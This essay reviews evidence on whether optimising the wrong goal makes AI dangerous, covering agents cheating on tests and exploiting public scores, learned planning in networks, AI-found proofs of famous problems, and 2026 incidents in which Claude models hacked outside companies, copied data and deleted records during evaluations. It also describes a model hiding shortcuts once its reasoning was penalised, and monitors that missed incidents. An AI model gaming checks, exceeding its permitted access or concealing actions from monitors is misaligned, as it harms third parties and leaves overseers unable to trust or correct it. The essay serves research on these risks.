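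In Phan and colleagues' tests, reminders to work honestly reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after one of the reminders. Agents cheated no less often in episodes where they suspected a test of their honesty. In one episode, after failing seven times to design a protein, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's designs, then opened the file in its next action.

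*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which plants loopholes in 21 text games, reports that a model's conduct in one setting does not predict its conduct in the next. A low rate of exploitation in one setting is therefore weak evidence of a low rate in another. The rate can also mislead within a single setting, because it does not measure how long the exploitation lasts. *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) reports that when users pressed coding agents to raise a public score, GPT models exploited the evaluation in 61% of runs and Claude models in 27%. But the Claude models that did so continued for longer, an average of 4.9 rounds compared with 1.8 for the GPT models.

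These experiments are good evidence that ordinary training often produces agents that pursue the score over the task, which is a premise of the argument that catastrophe is the default. They are much weaker evidence for the conclusion, because the temptations in them were answer keys and test files, and nobody knows whether an agent that opens an answer key would also seize a power grid if that raised its score. Agents have since broken into real companies' systems during evaluations, so the harm doesn't always stay inside the test. The experiments are also evidence against the claim that safe search is impossible, at least for tasks like these, because clear instructions, protected graders and a way to stop and ask removed most of the cheating with little downside. It is unclear whether these measures would work against a model that was looking for ways round them.

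### Whether trained networks search

Programmers wrote the tree search that picked the fake compiler, so the danger doesn't depend on networks learning to search by themselves. The inner alignment problem and Wentworth's proposal to retarget a learned search do depend on that. Hubinger and colleagues argued that behaviour can't show whether a network has learned to search, so researchers have examined networks' internals.

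The clearest evidence of learned planning comes from chess. Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a tree search, but the network can also choose a move alone, in a single pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network by itself on puzzles with one clearly best line of play. They trained a probe, a simple model that takes the network's internal activity as input, to predict the best move two turns ahead, which it did with 92% accuracy.

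A probe shows only that the network contains the information. To find out whether the network uses it, Jenner and colleagues replaced the activity at one square of the board at a time and measured the effect on the chosen move. The effect was unusually large for squares where later moves in the line would land. They also found components that carry information from the squares of future moves back to the squares of earlier ones. These results are hard to explain by rules of thumb about the current position.

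Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work and found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line. How far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles in which the network reaches the right move partway through its calculation and then drops it, and concludes that learned preferences for certain kinds of move override the look-ahead in these cases. Retargeting the search in such a network would therefore not give full control over what it did.

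Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, allows a more direct test. A wrong push can make a level unsolvable, so it helps to plan ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in planner. They reported that simple probes could read the agent's intended routes for itself and the boxes from its internal activity before it moved. When they altered that activity to represent a different route, the agent often took the new one.

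The best-known case of learned planning in a language model involves rhyme. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, features inside it represented possible endings, including "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that led up to that word.

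These interventions show that changing a network's plan changed what it did. The Sokoban agent took another route but was still trying to get the boxes onto their squares, and the language model was still finishing a poem. None of the experiments located the kind of search Wentworth hopes to retarget, with a separate part that scores plans and would accept a new goal. Shah expected much of a network's skill to lie in proposing good candidates for one particular task, and so far the chess results fit his picture more easily than Wentworth's.

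## What deployed systems have done

In 2026, AI systems ran far larger searches than any in these experiments. Some solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, and did no known damage. That same year, agents with much smaller tasks broke into the computers of real companies.

### Large searches for proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly could "blow up", with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a system of AI agents proved that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. (The official statement of the problem allows such a force.)

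OpenAI started on 1 September by giving groups of agents all the open Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars, and some easier questions. It asked some groups to show that Navier–Stokes flows always stay smooth and others to show that they don't. Nearly 100 agents settled one of the easier questions, about fluids without friction, in some 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them this result, and later passed the most useful ideas from each group to the rest. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished 88 hours after the effort began. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words), roughly as much text as a million novels. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports an OpenAI researcher's estimate that the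 computing cost several million dollars.

The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and OpenAI isolated and monitored them. Another model then took 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

The agents went less far beyond human ideas than their number suggests. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already shown how to build a blowup by combining infinitely many well-behaved flows. Each flow needed only a smooth force, but the remaining obstacle was that the combined force could be badly behaved. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's proof relied heavily on their work. So the search completed a human plan rather than drawing one at random from everything that someone could write.

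The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, which would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove it, but had raised the known minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026) reports that the attempt involved about 60 subagents, 650 failed ideas and 31 million tokens. The Navier–Stokes search produced about 4,000 times as much text.

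In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. In his account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked on a much simpler problem, and guided Claude to the right version of that idea for the Riemann Hypothesis. After that, he writes, Claude far outpaced him. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays a contrast between these months of expert guidance and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. A search can evidently go well beyond its expert guidance and still return something harmless, if it can return only a proof.

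Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean code and no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Nobody could have read that much in the day it took to confirm the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they checked instead:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it.
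2. The code compiles. Dozens of people tried this and produced the same exported proof.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement, which two independent tools confirmed.
4. Every step is valid. Several proof checkers by different programmers agreed, and two of them come with proofs that they can't accept a false one.

Only the first check depends on human judgement, and it covers a short definition, not 17 million lines.

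Compiling Lean code can run other programs contained in it, so a file that holds a valid proof could also attack the computer that compiles it. As a further precaution, the communities ran the proof checkers on an exported copy that could not run anything. But someone had to compile the original to make the copy, and dozens of people did, although nobody had read all the code. There is no sign that Claude put anything harmful in it, but compiling the code gave even a search for proofs a possible way to affect other people's computers.

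These results are further evidence that safe search is possible in mathematics, but they are much weaker evidence about searches with the wrong goal, because the goal here was almost exactly right. The score left out one thing mathematicians want, an understanding of why a theorem is true. Quanta Magazine reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who worked with Alpöge on fluid equations, wrote in his announcement that the first AI proof Alpöge sent him was "the most horrendous I have ever read". Making a proof clearer did not raise its score, much as protecting whatever the proxy omitted did not raise the score of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot. In this case people can try to recover the missing clarity by simplifying the proof.

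### Ngo's tasks in 2026

Ngo listed nine tasks to find out where the argument about dangerous plans starts to hold. AI has clearly done one of them, beating a chess grandmaster. Whether a model has written a poem as good as Shakespeare's is a matter of taste. No AI is known to have proved the Riemann hypothesis or founded a billion-dollar company by itself, and none has cured cancer, solved the alignment problem or taken over anything.

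Neither of the two finished tasks, chess and the mathematics, required a plan that took power from anyone. A chess program can only play chess, but Claude, the first system to do the mathematics, is a general-purpose model. The mathematics didn't require harmful actions, but other versions of Claude broke into real computer systems in the same year.

When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed mathematics in 2021, both had narrower systems in mind. Ngo imagined one that understood mathematics more deeply than people do, and perhaps nothing else. Yudkowsky thought that a large stock of memorised proof patterns, directed by a separate search like AlphaZero's, might be enough to prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach. He expected systems developed from modern machine learning to be dangerous once they were sufficiently superhuman at almost anything, but thought this would happen later for theorem-proving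 than for more profitable skills.

Later that month, Ngo and Yudkowsky exchanged written comments that come close to a prediction. Ngo expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many office jobs and many kinds of science while still less general than people had assumed those feats would require. Yudkowsky replied that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended, but not with one designing molecular machinery, which he called a different order of problem and a way to change the world's course. If an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis without taking over anything, that would fit both men's views and so couldn't decide between them. Progress on cancer would be more informative, especially if an AI planned its own experiments. Yudkowsky had placed an AI that only analyses data it did not help produce somewhere between mathematics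 and active science.

The proof itself alarmed Yudkowsky, whose reaction Mowshowitz also quotes. Yudkowsky wrote that people had named this problem in advance, more often than any other, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. He compared the news to a company announcing that it had enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%. That isn't weapons-grade, but the process might soon produce uranium that is.

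The comparison depends on how much of the remaining work people can test as easily as a proof. Volunteers confirmed the Riemann proof in a day. A trial of a cancer drug takes years, and a company's prospects depend on how customers and rivals behave, which no one can rerun as an experiment. Parts of AI research, such as making a program faster, are much closer to mathematics in this respect, so his worry is better founded there than for the rest of Ngo's list.

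### Agents that went past their limits

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. In September a longer report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added a fourth incident and examined the first three in detail. In each test, Anthropic had told a model to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a piece of secret text. The instructions didn't say which systems the model was allowed to attack. They said it had no internet access, but an error in the set-up, which an outside partner had built, left it connected. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that the released versions have.

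| Model | What it did | How it regarded its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public code library, then entered a security company's live database | Kept calling the internet a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
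| An internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties, then stopped | Took the internet for a replica until it realised its mistake |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to find a way to abandon the task | Not yet analysed in depth |

The model in the last case looked for an option to stop and call a human, but didn't have one. In the experiments, such an option sharply reduced cheating.

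The damage was small compared with what malicious software in a public library can do. The library removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, after fifteen outside systems had installed it. Anthropic believes that all fifteen belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to inspect them. The real company that Opus 4.7 attacked lost records, which is arguably the more concrete harm.

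In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about the models' beliefs from what they wrote. It now blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

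Anthropic has good evidence of bias in the case of Mythos 5. When the researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident by itself, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so only about 1% of the time. The researchers also restarted the model just before it committed to its plan and gave it stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it said the internet might be real rose from 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the exercise about as often as before, in roughly 45% of runs. When the model read a message saying outright that the system was live on the public internet, it never continued by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

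A reminder to leave other systems alone stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when three steps had passed since. An agent searching only for the best route to the secret text would presumably respond to the reminder the same way wherever it appeared. The fading effect looks more like what Anthropic calls momentum. The incident is therefore a poor match for a planner with one fixed aim, although the effect on people whose systems the model enters may be the same.

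In another respect, the incident matches the theory well. Mythos 5 briefly looked for money because it expected to have to pay for something its plan required. Nobody had trained or asked it to seek money, so this is a real case of an agent seeking resources for an unrelated task. When that failed, it found a free alternative and continued the exercise. Agents do sometimes pursue resources that would help them, but this is far short of pursuing power until people have none. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide what they had done.

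The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to attack anything. But it had already seen milder forms of both faults, and not only in hacking tests. In a business evaluation, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, which it had earlier described as unethical. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, so a faulty connection can't explain them.

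Anthropic has since begun monitoring more thoroughly and made the environments where it trains and tests models more secure. Outside partners must now meet set requirements before they run unreleased models without the safeguards against hacking. The company's earlier tests had not indicated misalignment this severe, so it also added new tests, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted systems.

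Isolation would have prevented the four incidents in the September report, and a similar precaution protected the Navier–Stokes search. But isolation can fail: Anthropic notes that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Both bodies of evidence involved strong search. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions, and the agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages. The difference was in the goals. A computer could check exactly whether the Navier–Stokes agents had achieved theirs, and they didn't need anyone else's systems to do it. Scoring a model on whether it finds a secret text doesn't account for how its actions affect other people along the way.

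### Failures that nobody notices

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Very few of those transcripts can have combined an instruction to attack with an accidental connection to the internet, so the search is weak evidence of how the models behave when both are present. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always wrote first that the setting was simulated, which was true, so their rate in a real incident could be much lower.

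The count also includes only detected incidents. The fourth incident happened in January but wasn't found until August, because the company's first search had missed the relevant transcripts. Anthropic also tested whether its current monitors would have caught the three main incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably blocked them. One that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst case, because Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that nothing was real and the monitor also treated this as true.

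Training can make this kind of failure more common. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which it accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by not writing about it. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone judging the run by the reasoning would have seen a large improvement and missed part of the problem. Farquhar and colleagues had warned of the same effect with their example of an agent that learns to get malicious software past a scanner. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

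The researchers found no evidence that Mythos 5 was aware of being misleading, and the models in all four incidents left their actions in plain view. A model that concealed its actions well would be missing from the record, so the record can't be used to count such models. It is better evidence that no catastrophe has happened, since people would notice one.

Deployed systems have avoided doing worse harm partly because they lacked the ability. Mythos 5 decided on its plan within its first 70 actions but needed more than 1,300 others to publish a single package, mostly because ordinary sign-up checks kept blocking it. The arguments for catastrophe concern systems that such obstacles would hardly slow down. Greater ability could offset improvements in conduct. If the fall from 80% to 30% in the simulated incident carried over to the real world, it would cut the expected harm by about three-fifths,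 provided each failure did no more damage than before. A model that could do three times as much damage per failure would cancel the gain.

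## What AI researchers say when asked

Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked machine-learning researchers about one version of the argument that powerful optimisation of the wrong goal is dangerous. Their answers are a rough measure of how persuasive the argument is to people familiar with the technology.

### The argument they were shown

The surveys use the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the argument. He argues that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can change will often push the others to extreme values, and that if people care about one of those, they may find the result highly undesirable.

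For example, suppose a program divides 100 units of water a day between a farm, which gets x, and the river below it, which gets y. People want both crops and a living river, so suppose x × y measures how good a division is for them. The best division is 50 units each, worth 2,500. But the program's objective is x alone. Each unit it takes from the river raises its score by one, including the last, so it gives the farm all 100 units and leaves the river none, which is worth zero to people.

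This doesn't always happen, which is why Russell writes "often". If the farm had its own well, draining the river wouldn't raise the program's score. If crops stopped benefiting after 60 units, the program would have no reason to take more, leaving 40 units in the river and a value to people of 2,400. The river runs dry only if taking its water always raises the score, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes assumes.

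AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the full text that researchers read. The text starts with the premises that a system's objective may not match human values and that any sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources to do its task. The passage about variables follows, and ends with the warning that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The survey then asks, "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?", and how valuable the problem is to work on today, and how hard it is, compared with other problems in AI.

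### How the answers changed

Each wave of the survey went to researchers who had recently published at leading conferences. The first two waves covered NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML, and the 2023 wave added three more conferences and a journal. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 figures below, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in a journal in October 2025) reports the 2023 figures.

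| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who took the survey | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Very important, or among the most important problems in the field | 39% | 58% | 54% |
| Among the most important problems in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| Harder or much harder than other problems | 33% | 57% | 57% |

Far fewer researchers thought the problem deserved extra work at the time. In 2016, 8% said it was more valuable to work on than other problems, and 63% said it was less valuable. By 2022, the figures were 27% and 40%. In 2023, respondents again did not generally rate it above other problems.

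Support for the argument clearly grew between 2016 and 2022. The later change is less certain, because most questions went to only a random part of the sample. If about as many people answered this question as answered one on the priority of safety research (263 in 2022 and 1,329 in 2023), the fall from 58% to 54% could easily be chance, but the fall from 21% to 13% in the highest category probably isn't. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the wide public attention to AI that followed did not make researchers rate the problem more highly.

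AI Impacts ran a fourth wave in 2024. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods still described the results as coming soon.

### What agreement means

The question combines several claims, and the answers don't show which of them people accept. A researcher who rejects the premise about self-preservation might still say that the argument points at an important problem, because they worry about badly chosen objectives. Another might accept every step but call the problem unimportant because they expect engineers to fix it.

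The wording may also encourage agreement. Respondents read an argument for concern with no counterargument, and three of the five answers begin with "yes". A fairer survey would also show half of them an objection, such as Thorstad's point that nobody picks an AI system's goals at random. But AI Impacts used the same text in every wave, so the wording can't easily explain why agreement rose.

The surveys show that the worry extends beyond a few campaigners and people who know little about AI, but they are much weaker evidence that the argument is correct. Grace and colleagues estimated that the whole 2023 survey took a median of 16 minutes, which left little time to check an argument. If respondents were persuaded by reasoning that theorists have already examined, their agreement doesn't strengthen it. Their opinions would add evidence if they came from experience, such as watching trained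 systems exploit their objectives, but the survey didn't ask for reasons.

In 2023, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about AI's future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of the research. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), 74 respondents described such misunderstandings, and five of them mentioned the belief that AI will go outside its programming. Russell's argument doesn't depend on that belief, since the program that drains the river pursues exactly the objective it was given.

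### The chance of catastrophe

The surveys also asked for probabilities. These are the 2023 answers:

| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect of human-level AI is "extremely bad", one of five options adding up to 100% | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% |
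| The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19% |

Everyone received the first question and one of the other three. The mean in the last row is higher than the mean in the second, but they can't both be right, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The 2022 survey showed the same pattern. AI Impacts suggested then that it might be noise, or that people find an outcome more likely when a question describes it in more detail. The second explanation now looks better, because the 2023 samples were much larger and a gap of that size between the two means would rarely arise by chance.

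Asking about extinction directly also raised the mean well above the 9% that people gave when they had to divide 100% among five outcomes. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how they were asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of other improbable events. AI researchers may be less suggestible, but their 5% is still only a rough estimate.

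Karger and colleagues got lower figures in 2022 when they asked people for the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of prediction. The survey question left out disempowerment, which the AI Impacts questions included. In another survey that year, 36% of 327 researchers who work on language and computing agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

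The median of 5% doesn't show whether AI researchers think catastrophe is the default outcome, because respondents were estimating what will actually happen, including the effect of any precautions people take. A researcher could think that strong searches built without precautions would end in catastrophe 90% of the time, but be 95% sure that people will take precautions and that these will work. That researcher would answer about 4.5%. The figures are better evidence that few researchers think catastrophe is inevitable, since only one respondent in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more. None of the questions was about whether safe search is possible, and a researcher can call a problem harder than others in AI while still thinking it can be solved.

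### Power-seeking and familiarity

The 2023 survey's closest question to instrumental convergence was about eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the results, reports that 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait that the median respondent considered less likely than not. The two answers are consistent if respondents expected most tasks to have clever solutions that need little power. Claude Mythos 5's brief search for money during a hacking test, 17 years before 2043, was arguably a small example of power-seeking.

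Respondents also worried more about misuse and social harm than about wrong goals. They rated eleven scenarios, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh by the share who called it an extreme concern. Higher-ranked scenarios included false information, authoritarian control and economic inequality.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the theory behind the argument. The experts fell into two clusters, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with safety concepts. Hearing the arguments may persuade people, or people who are already worried may seek them out.

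The AI Impacts data are inconsistent on whether researchers who have thought more about the social impact of very advanced AI are more worried about it. In one table of the 2023 results, 71% of those who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about it. But in another table, the median for both groups is 5% for the same outcome, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. On the questions about extinction, the medians were 9% for people who had thought more and 5% for those who had thought less. The safest reading is that people who have thought more about the subject are somewhat more worried.

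*Analyze Transcripts* summarises a project in which interviewers talked AI researchers through the alignment problem and the incentives that might lead an AI to seek power. Of these researchers, 76% had heard of AI safety and 41% had heard of AI alignment. Five or six months later, the interviewers followed up, and 51% of those they contacted again reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, while 15% said they had done something new at work as a result. People may overstate an interview's influence when the interviewers ask about it, but the reported changes at work suggest that some of the influence was real. Some of the researchers who weren't interested said they would need to see examples in current systems, and the incidents of 2026 have since provided a few.

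### Who answered

About 85% of the researchers invited in 2023 did not reply. Of those who did, 54% agreed that Russell's problem is very important. The share among everyone invited would be 8% if all the non-respondents disagreed and 93% if they all agreed, but nothing suggests that they differ so much from those who replied. The invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50, which should have attracted people with no special interest in risk. Only 10% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impact of machines smarter than humans. However, the emails also linked to the earlier surveys, so recipients could find out what to expect.

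Grace and colleagues compared samples of people who did and didn't reply to their survey. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited. Companies build the most capable systems, so the survey under-represents the people who work on them. In 2023, however, academics and industry researchers both gave a median 5% chance of extinction.

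### How their forecasts have fared

Even researchers who understand today's systems well may be poor at predicting what comes next. Their answers about timing depend heavily on wording. In 2023 they gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they gave even odds to nearly the same event, the automation of every occupation, only by 2116. On the first question, researchers asked to name a year for a given probability expected machines to reach that point in 17 years, while those asked to give a probability for a given year expected it in 34.

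AI researchers were badly wrong about mathematics. In 2023 they forecast even odds that AI would solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by about 2050. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026. The forecast question required an AI to work without further human input, and OpenAI moved agents between problems and passed ideas among them, but that help hardly accounts for an error of 24 years.

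Forecasts made shortly before the proof were closer but varied widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. The middle half of its experts put the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 between 30% and 81%.

The wording of a question also led to a reporting error with this panel. The organisers asked experts what share of the panel would eventually say that AI progress by 2030 most resembled a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. They first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but corrected the report after readers pointed out the difference, according to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The two are different because an expert who was 90% sure that progress would be slow, but expected the panel to be divided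 about how to describe it, could also have answered 23%.

Experts have sometimes overestimated AI progress as well as underestimated it. Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with the 2016 survey, later respondents expected 15 to take longer than the 2016 respondents had predicted. Errors in both directions are a reason to distrust researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, but they don't show whether those estimates are too high or too low.

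The mistake about mathematics matters more for their answers on what to work on. Most respondents in 2022 and 2023 thought Russell's problem was hard and very important, but didn't think working on it was more valuable than working on other problems. Some may have thought there was plenty of time. If so, that reason is much weaker now that AI has done something they didn't expect until mid-century.
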